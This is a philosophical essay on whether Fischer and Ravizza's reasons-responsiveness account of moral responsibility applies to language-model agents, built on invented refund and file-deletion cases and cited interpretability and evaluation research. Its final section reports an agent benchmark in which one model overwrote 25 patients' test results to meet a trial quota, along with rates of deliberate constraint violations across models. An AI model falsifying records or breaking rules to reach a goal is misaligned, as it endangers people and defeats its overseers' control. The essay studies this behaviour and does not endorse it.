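If the weights alone count as the mechanism, its boundary is sharp, because anyone can check whether two copies of a model have the same weights. But a model uses the same weights to write sonnets, play villains and screen loan applications, so all its decisions would come from one mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza draw finer distinctions for people. The hypnotised ticket buyer has the same brain as before, and so does Brown if the device switches on, yet in both cases a different mechanism takes over. A defender of the weights-only view could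 reply that hypnosis and electrical stimulation change the brain's activity, while a prompt never changes the weights. But a prompt does change the model's activity, and the weights are more like the brain's wiring, which hypnosis needn't change either.

The second candidate adds the system prompt to the mechanism. This is somewhat plausible, because the system prompt usually stays the same across customers and developers train models to give it priority over what users write. On this view, the deletion changes the mechanism, so the refund that follows is no evidence about the mechanism that produced the refusal. To test that mechanism, the company would have to keep the system prompt fixed and change the woman's message.

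Taken literally, though, this candidate counts the mechanism as new whenever someone corrects a comma in the system prompt. Many system prompts also contain the date or the customer's name, so the company would have a new mechanism every day or for every customer. The candidate also makes the mechanism depend on where the company puts a sentence. If "Never make exceptions" were at the top of the woman's message instead of in the system prompt, deleting it would leave the mechanism the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that moving instructions between these two places often changes a model's verdict, but affecting the decision isn't enough to make something part of the mechanism, since reasons affect decisions too.

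A human clerk might receive the same order in a memo. If the clerk refuses the refund because of the memo but would have paid without it, we would normally say that the clerk used the same way of deciding in both cases and responded to a difference in the orders. Treating the system prompt as part of the mechanism rules out this description for the model. But some system prompts also assign the model a character, which seems closer to a change in how it decides.

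### Personas inside the model

On the third candidate, the mechanism stays the same as long as the model keeps the same persona, however the company rewords the system prompt. Deleting "Never make exceptions" therefore keeps the mechanism if the model was the same helpful assistant with the rule as without it, but replaces the mechanism if the rule had turned the assistant into a rigid bureaucrat.

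Researchers have found ways to look for such a change inside a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used opposing system prompts to make two small open-weight models show or avoid a trait such as sycophancy. They then subtracted one average internal state from the other:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at a given layer, and v is the persona vector. When the researchers added v to h as the model wrote, the trait became stronger. They also measured how far h already pointed in the direction of v just before the model began its answer, and this predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait.

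The travel company could build a vector for rigidity in this way and compare its readings with and without the sentence about exceptions. A large difference would suggest that deleting the sentence had changed the persona. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the readings predicted behaviour mainly by distinguishing clearly different system prompts, and did less well when the prompts were similar. The readings are also a matter of degree, so the company would have to decide how large a difference counts as a change of persona.

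The customer's message can also shift the persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of three open-weight models as they played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in how close they were to the models' usual assistant persona. In longer conversations, the models tended to drift from that persona when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature, but conversations about coding kept them close to it.

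This is a problem for the refund case, because the customer expresses grief. Suppose her description of her husband's death shifts the model towards a warmer persona, and it grants the refund. If a new persona is a new mechanism, her reason for a refund has replaced the mechanism it was supposed to test. Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of the Plezu addict would support that conclusion, but McKenna's objection applies again, since we could just as well say that one mechanism becomes more sympathetic in response to grief, as most people do.

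How the persona comes about may also matter. Adding a persona vector directly to a model's internal state closely resembles the electronic manipulation that Fischer and Ravizza treat as a different mechanism. A system prompt that specifies the same persona is more like an instruction to an actor. Yet both methods could leave the model in much the same state, and anyone who identifies the mechanism with the persona would have to count them as the same mechanism.

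A new mechanism isn't necessarily unresponsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists secretly implant a very strong urge to be violent. She attacks a friend, though she would have resisted the urge if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. They hold that Judith isn't responsible, because she hasn't made the implanted mechanism her own, but they accept that it can react to reasons. The rigid persona might likewise be weakly reactive. The company would have to test that persona to find out, because the refund paid by the ordinary assistant wouldn't show how the persona reacts.

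### The computation and the whole agent

The fourth candidate is the computation that led to the refusal. This fits the idea behind the theory well, since the encyclopedia describes the mechanism as the narrower set of an agent's features that helped cause the action. Much of what the weights can do played no role in this refusal.

If the exact computation must stay the same, no edit to the prompt meets the requirement, because even an extra space changes the numbers the model computes. Human decisions would also fail it, since no two episodes of thinking involve exactly the same brain activity. The word "kind" in the definition rules out this reading. We should ask instead whether the model processed the two requests in the same way.

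There are at least two possibilities. The model may have weighed the bereavement against the rule when it refused, and weighed it again without the rule when it paid, which looks like one mechanism. Or the words "Never make exceptions" may have led to a refusal regardless of the rest of the message, and deleting them let a different process produce the refund. Swapping internal patterns, as Gurnee and colleagues did, could help distinguish these possibilities. If replacing the representation of the husband's death with one of a change of plans made refusal more likely while the rule was in place, the model was probably weighing the bereavement even when it refused.

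But any two computations are alike in some respects and different in others. When a model runs on two different prompts, it uses the same weight matrices but computes different activations. Interpretability research can describe what happens at each level of detail, but it can't determine which level matters for responsibility.

The last candidate is everything the company has put into service: the weights, the system prompt, the program that issues refunds, the booking records and any notes saved from earlier conversations. This is the closest match to Ginet's agent as he was. When the company's agent refused, it had an instruction never to make exceptions, so deleting the instruction seems to produce a different agent. But people receive new orders without becoming different agents, and an agent that saves notes changes a little with every customer. If each note replaced the mechanism,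 nothing the agent did tomorrow could be evidence about the mechanism it has today.

Tools raise another problem. Suppose the model decides to pay, but the refund program blocks any payment over $50. If the program is part of the mechanism, the mechanism fails to produce the refund. If it is part of the surroundings, it is an obstacle like the faulty steering in Fischer's second driving example, and we should imagine the case without it. Yishai Cohen suggests that a mechanism's responsiveness depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties. Cyr and Tognazzini grant this for the sake of argument, though they think Cohen argues for it too quickly. Even if Cohen is right, we would still have to decide whether the refund program is inside the agent or outside it.

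### Too broad or too narrow

If the mechanism is just the weights, every possible prompt counts, including one that tells the model to be generous to widows. A model told to ignore grief completely would pass the test because it would pay under different instructions. This helps the triviality argument. The argument's critic combined swapped paragraphs with a report of forged payslips and assumed that the mechanism stayed the same. On a narrower view of the mechanism, the swap might have changed how the model processed the application. If so, the rejection would not be evidence about the original approval, even on the loose reading.

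At the other extreme, the mechanism includes the full prompt. A new reason can reach a model of this kind only as text in its prompt, even when it comes from tools or saved notes. So any scenario that presents a new reason has a different prompt, and therefore a different mechanism. With the prompt fixed, only the random choice of tokens can vary, and a refund that resulted from chance would not be given for a reason. No model could be weakly reactive, however sensibly it behaved, because the definition would leave no scenario in which to test it.

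With people, we can roughly distinguish the reasons they encounter from how they deal with them. A language model, however, receives its character, its instructions, the facts and the customer's request in a single text. Any position between the two extremes must hold part of that text fixed and let the rest vary, and it is tempting to choose whichever part gives the verdict one wants.

### A reason for a middle choice

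We can choose better by asking why the theory holds the mechanism fixed. Fischer and Ravizza, quoted in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, explain that some reaction in another scenario makes it plausible that the actual mechanism has the "executive power" to react to the actual incentive. To learn about that power, we have to vary the reasons and hold fixed whatever determines how the agent deals with them. A sentence in the prompt therefore belongs to the mechanism if it changes how the model deals with reasons, and to the circumstances if it only supplies another reason.

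"Never make exceptions" could do either, but the company can investigate without changing the system prompt. It could strengthen the case for a refund, for instance by adding that the law entitles the woman to one, or add a note to her booking record that a manager has approved an exception.

If the model now pays because of the manager's approval, it was treating the instruction as something that other reasons can outweigh or cancel. Deleting the instruction would then leave the mechanism the same, but the company doesn't need the deletion as evidence, because it already has a scenario with the same system prompt in which the model does otherwise for a sufficient reason. If the model still refuses, the instruction has probably replaced the weighing of reasons with a fixed response, which would mean that the refund after the deletion came from a different mechanism. A few refusals wouldn't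 prove this, since an untested reason might still have moved the model. Either way, the deletion does little to show that the original refusal was weakly reactive.

Ishtiyaque Haji defends a comparable middle position for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds fixed the desire that leads to the action, whatever gives that desire its strength, and the agent's evaluative scheme, which is roughly the standards the agent uses to judge what is worth doing. A persona is probably a language model's nearest equivalent to such a scheme. Haji published this view in 1998, so he can't have designed it to produce a particular verdict about chatbots. The encyclopedia does count the view's good verdicts about severe addiction in its favour, but a general rule can legitimately draw support from its verdicts in other cases. The support is circular only when it comes from the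 case in dispute, and the company could guard against this by writing down what it will hold fixed before it runs any tests.

Some prompts will remain hard to classify. "Be strict about refunds" gives the model a reason to refuse a refund, and may also make it less responsive to other reasons. If the model refuses a refund with that sentence in the prompt and grants it without, there may be no definite answer to whether the same mechanism produced both decisions.

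## Whether one reaction shows a general ability to react

Even once we have settled what counts as the mechanism and found a scenario that meets all four clauses of weak reactivity, the reason that moves the agent in that scenario is often not the one the agent actually ignored. A ticket buyer might have promised the $50 to a sister, known that this was reason enough not to buy, and bought the ticket anyway. The same buyer would have gone home if the ticket had cost $5 million. It isn't obvious that this reaction to the price is evidence about whether the promise could have stopped the purchase.

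Fischer and Ravizza think one reaction does show a general ability to react, because they claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Much of the case for weak reactivity depends on this claim.

### From one reason to all of them

In the 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza infer something about the actual situation from what happens in another possible world. If the mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason there, they argue, the same kind of mechanism can react to the reason that was actually present, and this general capacity helps to make the agent responsible. Step by step, the argument seems to be this:

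1. In some scenario, the mechanism turns a recognised reason into a choice and an action.
2. So it has a capacity for turning recognised reasons into action.
3. This is a single general capacity, which works on any reason.
4. So the mechanism can turn the actual reason into action.

The argument depends on the third step. Without it, the buyer's reaction to the price would show only that the buyer can react to prices, and we would need another scenario to show that the buyer can react to promises. As Todd and Tognazzini point out, this step implies that no agent can have a local deficiency in reactivity, an inability to act on a particular reason while being able to act on others.

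The step has some appeal. The buyer needs different knowledge to recognise that a price is absurd than to recognise that a promise is binding, so someone could easily manage one and not the other. But once the buyer has recognised either reason, the remaining task is the same, to decide against the ticket and put the wallet away. The claim also fits ordinary weakness of will. Fischer's basketball fan ignores a deadline but would have stayed home if the ticket had cost $1,000, and most of us would say he could have stayed home for the deadline too.

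Kant made a similar argument long before Fischer and Ravizza's book. *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin 2013) quotes his example of a man who says that his lust is irresistible. Kant asks whether the man would control himself if he were going to be hanged on a gallows in front of the house as soon as he had satisfied his desire, and thinks we can easily guess that he would. The legal theorist Stephen Morse similarly argues that an addict's cravings are resistible, since the addict would resist them with a gun to his head.

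These threats show that the urge is not literally irresistible. They don't show that the man could have resisted it for a lesser reason. A very simple model makes the gap visible. Suppose an agent acts on a recognised reason whenever

s > r

where s is the force with which the reason moves the agent, and r is the resistance from fear, craving or habit. If a threat with a force of 100 succeeds, we learn that r is below 100. A reason with a force of 60 may still fail every time. There is only one capacity in this model, and it handles every kind of reason in the same way, but it doesn't work on every reason. The third step of the argument needs both halves, and the thought about the wallet supports only the first.

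### Fred's daughter's wedding

Alfred Mele's agoraphobe, Fred, is the standard test case. He has stayed indoors for ten years, although his family has often tried to persuade him to come out and has offered him many incentives. Recently he missed his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of raging fires than of going outside. If the house had been on fire on the day of the wedding, he would have left and even gone on to the ceremony, so he seems to meet the condition. Mele still doubts that Fred is responsible for staying inside, because Fred isn't responsible for having the phobia and it takes something as frightening as a fire to overcome it.

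In their 2000 reply, Fischer and Ravizza set aside people who brought a phobia or addiction on themselves, because their theory can trace those people's responsibility to their earlier actions. Someone who is not at fault in this way but has an irresistible urge lacks control and isn't responsible. Someone whose brain another person is manipulating also lacks control. Fred is in neither position, since his urge to stay indoors is strong but not irresistible. Fischer and Ravizza think this difference matters, whatever we call it, and they mark it by calling Fred responsible.

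But they would not be inclined to call Fred blameworthy, and to that extent they agree with Mele. Even if Fred is an apt target for resentment, that doesn't settle whether anyone ought to resent him, all things considered. They suggest that a theory of blame could consider how drastic an incentive Fred needs.

In a footnote, Fischer and Ravizza apply the "all of a piece" doctrine to Fred's case and say that his mechanism can respond even to the actual reason, the wedding. This is a bold claim about someone whom ten years of persuasion have not moved. They could have replied that the fire would bring a different mechanism into play, as they do for the drug addict who would refuse Plezu only for an energising reason. Instead they accept that Fred's own mechanism would get him out of the house in a fire, and that it could have done so for his daughter's wedding.

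The reply establishes that Fred differs from a marionette, but Mele can accept this and still hold that Fred isn't responsible. The distinction between responsibility and blame also helps less than it seems. Fischer and Ravizza illustrate it with morally neutral acts, for which nobody deserves blame. Suppose that Fred had instead watched from the window as a neighbour's child drowned in a pond, an omission that would not be neutral. If he recognised the reason to go out and was able to act on it, we need to know why he wouldn't be to blame. The natural answer is that it would have been terribly hard for him. But then whether he is to blame depends on how hard going out would have been, and a condition that one scenario can satisfy doesn't measure that.

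### Spheres of responsiveness

By 2006 Fischer was less attached to the verdict on Fred. Mele thought the theory had things backwards, and Fischer admits he isn't sure what to say about such cases. He tries to capture the clear cases with natural principles, expects some jarring results in borderline cases, and adjusts principles and judgments to each other. He doesn't think Fred counts decisively against the theory, but he is willing to "beef up" the reactivity condition, as Mele had suggested, so that people with maladies as severe as Fred's don't meet it.

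Fischer describes the stronger condition using "spheres of responsiveness". A reaction in one of the outer spheres, such as Fred's reaction to the fire, might not show enough responsiveness for responsibility. Fischer concedes that the borders would be hard to draw and doesn't try to draw them. He argues that the main parts of the theory would remain after the change, because responsibility would still depend on guidance control and be compatible with determinism.

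In a footnote, he says that the spheres are consistent with the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, which he now calls "not entirely uncontentious". He reasons that some reactions can be very hard for an agent even if none is beyond the agent's capacity. The two are consistent, but the claim can no longer explain why a single scenario is enough, as it was supposed to. If responsibility also requires that reacting not be too difficult, one scenario in an outer sphere isn't enough, even if it proves that the agent can react to everything. Someone who accepts the spheres will therefore judge Fred the same way whether or not they also accept the claim.

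### Local failures

Many philosophers had already rejected the doctrine. Todd and Tognazzini name Derk Pereboom, Michael McKenna and Gary Watson among its critics. McKenna describes his criticism as similar to Mele's. He says Fischer and Ravizza could escape it by requiring stronger reactivity, which could still be weaker than the receptivity they require.

One of Brink and Nelkin's two objections is that if reacting to one reason shows a general ability to react, one could equally well say that anyone who can recognise some moral reasons can recognise any of them. Fischer and Ravizza don't accept this, which is why they require a pattern of recognition. They can partly answer that recognising different reasons takes different knowledge. That explains why someone might recognise some reasons but not others, but it doesn't show that anyone who can react to one reason can react to any other.

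Brink and Nelkin's second objection is that the doctrine makes a psychological claim they see no reason to accept. It implies that anyone who can react to a reason in one extreme situation can also do so in more ordinary ones. They think someone's fear of public spaces could be so paralysing that only an imminent threat of death would get them out of the house. If so, they would excuse that person, at least in part.

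They also describe failures of self-control that have little to do with irresistible urges. Clinical depression can leave people too listless to do what they think best. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his skull, and afterwards had considerable difficulty doing what he judged he ought to do. Damage like Gage's seems to affect a fairly general capacity, which is some support for the idea that there is one. A phobia, by contrast, can affect a narrow range of choices for a whole lifetime. Fred presumably acts on reasons all day, such as when he answers the telephone or turns off the oven before dinner burns, but he fails to act on reasons to go outside.

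There may also be more than one way to react to the same reason. Brink and Nelkin borrow Mele's distinction between conquering a desire by resisting it and circumventing it by making it hard to act on. An alcoholic might be hopeless at refusing a drink but good at throwing out the bottles and avoiding old drinking partners. Willpower matters most for conquering a desire and foresight for circumventing it, so "the capacity to react" may cover several skills.

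For comparison, the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, excuses people who, because of a mental disease or defect, lack "substantial capacity" to appreciate that their conduct is wrong or to conform to the law. A defendant who could have obeyed the law only at gunpoint would have some capacity to conform, but hardly substantial capacity.

Fischer and Ravizza are most convincing about ordinary people who give in to temptation. Apart from the one scenario, we know that such people have usually acted on similar reasons before, and we know from our own lives what it is like to ignore a deadline we could have met. We can therefore reasonably infer from the basketball fan's reaction to the ticket price that the fan could have stayed home to write. Fred's ten years of failed attempts are evidence against a similar inference about him.

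### An agent that stops for lawsuits

With a language model, we can't take this background for granted. A company might use one as an agent to delete the files of customers whose accounts have closed. Suppose that it stops deleting only when the word "lawsuit" appears in the notes on an account. Call this agent A, and compare it with agent B, which stops when the files matter to a legal case that is still going on, however the note describes it. The results are invented:

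| Note on the account | Sufficient reason to stop? | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer needs these files for a lawsuit." | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| "She is suing her landlord and these are her evidence." | Yes | Deletes | Stops |
| "The lawsuit is over and she wants everything deleted." | No | Stops | Deletes |
| "These are a patient's only medical records." | Yes | Deletes | Deletes |
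| "We closed this account by mistake." | Yes | Deletes | Deletes |

Suppose also that when someone shows either agent any of the four notes that contain a sufficient reason, the agent correctly answers that the company should keep the files.

Agent A stops in one case and ignores equally good reasons in others, but it isn't a counterexample to the "all of a piece" claim, because the claim doesn't apply to it. As the third row shows, Agent A stops because of a word, not for the reason the first note gives. On the full reading, none of its stops counts as a reaction to a reason, so there is no first success to generalise from. Agent A does show that a single test can mislead, because anyone who had tried only the first note would have credited it with reacting to legal claims.

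Agent B is the real test. Suppose it recognises the customer's need for evidence and stops for that reason. It is then weakly reactive, and if one reaction shows a general ability to react, it can also stop for the medical records. Nothing in the table supports this. Training may have taught agent B to protect only evidence, in which case it has no general capacity that it is failing to use. Fred's fear at least explains what keeps him from the wedding. Agent B has no obvious counterpart to that fear, so "it could have stopped, but it didn't" may be just a hopeful description of an agent that never stops for medical records.

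Todd and Tognazzini discuss a weaker claim, that receptivity is only "part of a piece". Someone who sees that promising Jim something is a reason to do it should be able to see the same about a promise to Jill, even if they can't see other types of reason. Todd and Tognazzini find this claim appealing, though they don't think it rescues the theory. One could make a parallel claim about reactivity. Agent B's reaction to the landlord case would then show that it can react to other legal cases, but not whether it can react to medical records. That is a more sensible inference for a model, but someone has to decide which reasons belong to the same type. "Do not destroy evidence" and "do not destroy what people need" both cover the first two notes, but only the latter rule covers the medical records.

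The company can look for a general capacity by measuring partial effects. Suppose agent B stops in 2% of runs when the account has no note. If the medical note raises this to 30%, and an irrelevant note of the same length leaves it at 2%, the medical reason has some effect but usually not enough to make the agent stop. The company could then add a letter from the patient's doctor, or mention that the patient is about to have an operation. If the rate climbs as the reasons get stronger, agent B fits the simple model of force and resistance, and its reaction to lawsuits probably draws on the same capacity. If the rate stays at 2% whatever the company adds, the reaction to lawsuits is more likely to be a separate habit. Similarly, we would think differently of Fred if he had put on his suit and got as far as the front door.

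### The same reason in another form

A model might also react to a reason in one form and ignore it in another. The customer's legal case could appear in a paraphrase, in Portuguese, or in an email three hundred pages into a log. The agent might mention the case in a conversation but overlook it while calling the program that deletes files. Not all of these are failures to react. If the agent can't read Portuguese, it hasn't recognised the reason, and the "all of a piece" claim doesn't cover recognition. To check for recognition, the company can ask the agent which considerations count against deleting the files. An agent that names the legal case and deletes the files anyway has failed to react. However, the question may draw attention to something the agent missed while it was working, so it is better to look for mentions of the case in what the agent wrote before it acted.

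Libert and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence about paraphrase. The insider trade was equally illegal in every variant of their scenario, yet Llama 3.3 never broke the law in one variant and usually broke it in another. If the illegality stopped the model in the first variant, its reaction to that reason didn't carry over to the other wording.

Yet some reactions do carry over from one wording to another. Averaged over five wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's pension. Because no single wording can exceed 100%, the first average means the rate was at least about 80% under every wording. Similarly, the second means it was at most about 10%. So the heavy cost lowered the rate by at least roughly 70 points under every wording the experimenters tried, even though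 rewording shifted the same model's decisions by up to 99 points elsewhere.

These findings are consistent if wording can raise or lower a model's resistance to a reason. A burden as heavy as half a pension would then change the model's choice under any wording, while a consideration that is barely strong enough would change it only under some. GPT-5.4's steadiness in the financial scenario once one option was plainly better also fits this explanation. But a strong reason isn't always enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still passed over that option in about 30% of runs.

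Changing the task may matter more than rewording the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" and "French", Claude named a different author but kept writing in the same language. This is only indirect evidence, because the language of a passage is not a reason for action. But it shows that the same information can reach two outputs by different routes, and that an experimenter can alter one without disrupting the other. If reasons affect behavior in the same way, an agent that stops for a legal case when it answers questions may have a separate route, or none, for stopping when it runs the deletion program.

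### What one success is worth

One success is weak evidence about how an agent reacts to other reasons. Suppose the company picks a sufficient reason at random from a large collection and agent B stops. With 95% confidence, the company can conclude only that agent B reacts to at least 5% of the collection, because an agent with a lower rate would have stopped less than 5% of the time. To conclude with the same confidence that agent B reacts to at least 95% of the collection, the company would need 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

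We can establish weak reactivity by searching for a success and ignoring every failure, so we don't even need to pick a reason at random. If an agent reacts to one reason in a hundred, about 95% of searches through 300 randomly chosen reasons will find at least one success. One success shows that the agent's rate of reacting is above zero, which is all the condition requires.

Fischer and Ravizza could fairly object that having a capacity does not depend on how often one uses it. The basketball fan might ignore every deadline for a year and still have been able to meet them. But the claim that he was able then needs support beyond his single success, and our general knowledge of people provides it. For agent B, the support would have to come from tests on other kinds of reason, from partial effects like those of the medical note, or from the model's internal workings. If researchers found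 an internal pattern that leads agent B to stop, and found that medical records and wrongly closed accounts strengthen it as legal cases do, they would have good evidence of a shared capacity. The company could then treat one success with a lawsuit as some evidence that agent B can react to the other reasons, even if it had not yet stopped for any of them.

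## Whether orderly recognition of reasons makes up for weak reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza have another defence, which doesn't depend on the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. They never relied on weak reactivity alone to separate responsible agents from the rest, because they also rely heavily on regular receptivity. An easy eyesight test for drivers does no harm if the road test is hard. The hash program, for example, fails the receptivity condition too.

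This is a good answer to the triviality argument. The instability that a critic cites as proof that a model reacts to reasons may also be evidence that the model doesn't recognise them properly. The scope of the defence depends on what regular receptivity can exclude.

### Edwina and the Yankees cap

McKenna's Edwina is the sort of agent that regular receptivity excludes. Suppose she helps Edward, and would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap. To make the cap a sufficient reason, we can imagine that a gang has sworn to shoot anyone who helps a man wearing one. Edwina would see the danger and walk away. But if the gang had sworn the same about men in red scarves, and Edward wore one, she would see no reason to refuse. She meets all four clauses of weak reactivity, yet she seems hardly saner than the killer on the ferry.

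Adding the Beatles song and the smell of garlic doesn't help, because Edwina could reach any number of reasons the theory required with more oddities. And even if we knew about the cap, the song and the garlic, we still couldn't say whether she would recognise a threat to her own child as a reason. With most people, we can infer a good deal about the rest from a few answers. Someone who sees a likely broken leg as a reason to stay away will see likely death as one too.

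Regular receptivity requires such a pattern, and Fischer and Ravizza use the imagined interview to test for it. The interview doesn't have to take place because, as Todd and Tognazzini explain, the agent need only be disposed to give answers that make sense of the pattern.

### Interviewing a model

We can actually conduct the interview with a language model. The bank could ask its loan model thousands of questions about hypothetical applicants, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer influenced the next. Suppose its answers treat forged payslips as a sufficient reason to reject an application when the facts come in a paragraph or a numbered list, but not when they come in a bulleted list. No preference or belief makes sense of that pattern. If such shifts are common, the model fails regular receptivity, even if it occasionally rejects an application for a good reason.

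But some changes of presentation affect recognition in a way that an interviewer could understand. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models and edited the prompts to find its causes. They asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by an input called "max", rounds down and adds an input called "min". With max set to 10 and min to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30. Renaming the inputs didn't change the arithmetic, but the original names might lead a tired programmer to make the same mistake.

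They contrast such cases with behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as when small edits to a prompt change a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. A model has Edwina's problem if its recognition of reasons shifts in this way, but if it shifts as it did with the misleading input names, the model is making the sort of mistake that regular receptivity allows.

An interviewer also has to decide how far to trust a model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, then tested the edit. Training on these questions made two models much better at answering them, even for kinds of prompt not covered in training. But another model, Claude Opus 4.8, did about as well from the transcript alone. When they trained two models on each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. Mayne, Kang and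 colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They found that every model's explanations helped to predict its answers to related cases, and that models had some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacked.

The bank can present the hypothetical cases to the model instead of asking it to predict its own answers, so the bank needn't settle this dispute. A more serious limitation, which also arose for the file-deleting agents, is that a question can draw the model's attention to a reason it would miss while working. Almost all the tests that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed share this limitation.

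### Tony's blind spot

An agent's recognition of reasons can be orderly and still have a gap. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. Tony recognises that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, that Brian's pain is a reason not to slap him, and so on for everyone except you. There is no possible scenario in which his mechanism operates and he recognises your pain as a reason not to slap you. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised. Yet his recognition is orderly apart from this gap, and in some scenario he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. So he seems to have guidance control when he slaps you.

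Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such a strange gap makes the whole pattern impossible to understand. That would excuse Tony for slapping you, but it would also excuse him for slapping Jessica, even when he knows that her pain counts against it. The theory gives the wrong answer either way, because regular receptivity is a property of the whole mechanism, while responsibility concerns one action and the reasons against it.

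Insisting that anyone who recognises one reason of a given type can recognise the others doesn't help. Todd and Tognazzini, who credit the point to Randolph Clarke, change the story so that Tony can't recognise anyone's pain as a reason but recognises every other type of reason. If pain is the only reason against the slap, the problem returns. They therefore also require that there be some scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this requirement when he slaps you but meets it when he slaps Jessica.

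The added requirement works less well for models that fail to recognise a reason only when it is presented in a certain form. Suppose the travel company's model recognises bereavement as a reason for a refund unless the customer writes in capital letters. A widow writes in capitals, and the model refuses. It would have recognised the same reason in ordinary type, so it meets the added requirement. But a clerk who can't read a smudged line could also have recognised its contents in a clean copy, and we wouldn't normally blame the clerk. Fischer and Ravizza could excuse the clerk through their separate requirement about knowledge. The added requirement doesn't excuse the clerk because, like weak reactivity, it needs only one scenario.

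### Good judgment, random action

An agent that recognises every reason but hardly ever acts on one is a harder case for the defence than Tony, who fails to recognise a reason. Suppose the company that deletes the files of closed accounts tries a new agent, agent C. Before each deletion, agent C lists the reasons for keeping the file and weighs them correctly, however the note on the account is worded. It then draws a random number from 1 to 100, follows its assessment if the number is 1, and otherwise deletes the file.

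Agent C deletes a patient's only medical records after assessing that it should keep them, so it recognised the reason to keep them. If it had drawn a 1, the same process would have led it to keep the records because of that assessment, whereas it would have deleted a worthless file on the same draw. The full reading excludes cases where a reason and an action merely coincide, but here the action depends on the reason, so agent C meets all four clauses. Its recognition is orderly and includes moral reasons, so its mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive. It also meets Todd and Tognazzini's added requirement, because it recognised the actual reason.

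The claim that reactivity is all of a piece doesn't help either, because it is true of agent C. On a draw of 1, agent C can react to any reason whatever. What it lacks is any regular connection between recognising a reason and acting on it:

P(acts on the reason) = P(recognises it) × P(acts on it, given that it recognises it)

Regular receptivity constrains the probability that an agent recognizes a good reason. Weak reactivity requires only that the probability of acting on a recognized reason be above zero in at least one case. Agent C recognizes every good reason but acts on each with probability 0.01, so on average it acts on one good reason in a hundred.

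Making the receptivity condition stricter cannot change this. Agent C could have a twin that recognises exactly the same reasons and always acts on them. Either both agents or neither will meet any condition that concerns only recognition, so such a condition must either admit agent C or exclude its reliable twin.

Fischer and Ravizza might say that a draw of 1 activates a different mechanism. Then the mechanism that deleted the medical records never reacts to reasons, and the theory gives the right verdict. But the agent assesses, draws and acts in the same way every time, and the reply divides this process in two based only on the number drawn. They might also point out that chance needn't destroy control. That is true if reasons still have a large influence on what happens, but here the patient's need raises the chance of keeping the file only from 0% to 1%.

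The weak-willed book thief would probably give in less often if the theft were riskier or the book duller. But agent C would be no more likely to keep a file, however strong the reasons for keeping it.

### How closely models follow their own judgment

Snoswell and colleagues think that current models understand morality much better than they behave, and that their understanding doesn't predict their behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. To find out whether any real model resembles agent C, we need experiments that measure judgment and action separately.

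*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values into 7,392 cases. In each case, a model rated its agreement with a value and then, in a separate prompt, chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. For each of the seven models, the choice conflicted with the rating in 14% to 19% of cases. Unrelated ratings and choices would conflict far more often, in about a third of cases or more, given Shen and colleagues' estimate that 70% to 80% of answers were "agree". But in 1,385 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,421 conflicts, the model rejected the value and then chose the action that expressed it.

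Not all of these conflicts show a failure to act on a reason, either. For example, delegating tasks and holding a team to deadlines supposedly endorses "social power", but someone who dislikes social power might do this for good reasons. The models also only selected descriptions of actions and never had to carry them out.

A game gives a cleaner measure, because the right move follows from a calculation. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma2 27B choose repeatedly between buttons that paid out different average rewards. They told it to use a well-known algorithm, which in its standard form gives each button *a* the score

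Uₐ = x̄ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ)

and presses the button with the highest score. Here x̄ₐ is the button's average reward so far, nₐ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The second term favours buttons that the player has rarely tried. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. Even when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

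The failures aren't random, although they look like agent C's at first. The model usually reasoned correctly that it should try a new button, then pressed one it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. It resembles Fred, who acts on most reasons but not on those that require leaving the house. Further training with rewards also narrowed the gap between models' reasoning and their actions. But Gemma2 is an old and fairly small model, and the task involved no moral reasons.

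*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 much stronger models on realistic office tasks. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The other 25 have a test result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. MiniMax-M2.7 treated these results as probable typing errors and overwrote all 25. Across 40 such scenarios, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The researchers then had each model rate its own violating runs, and the share rated unethical ranged from 61% to 96% across models.

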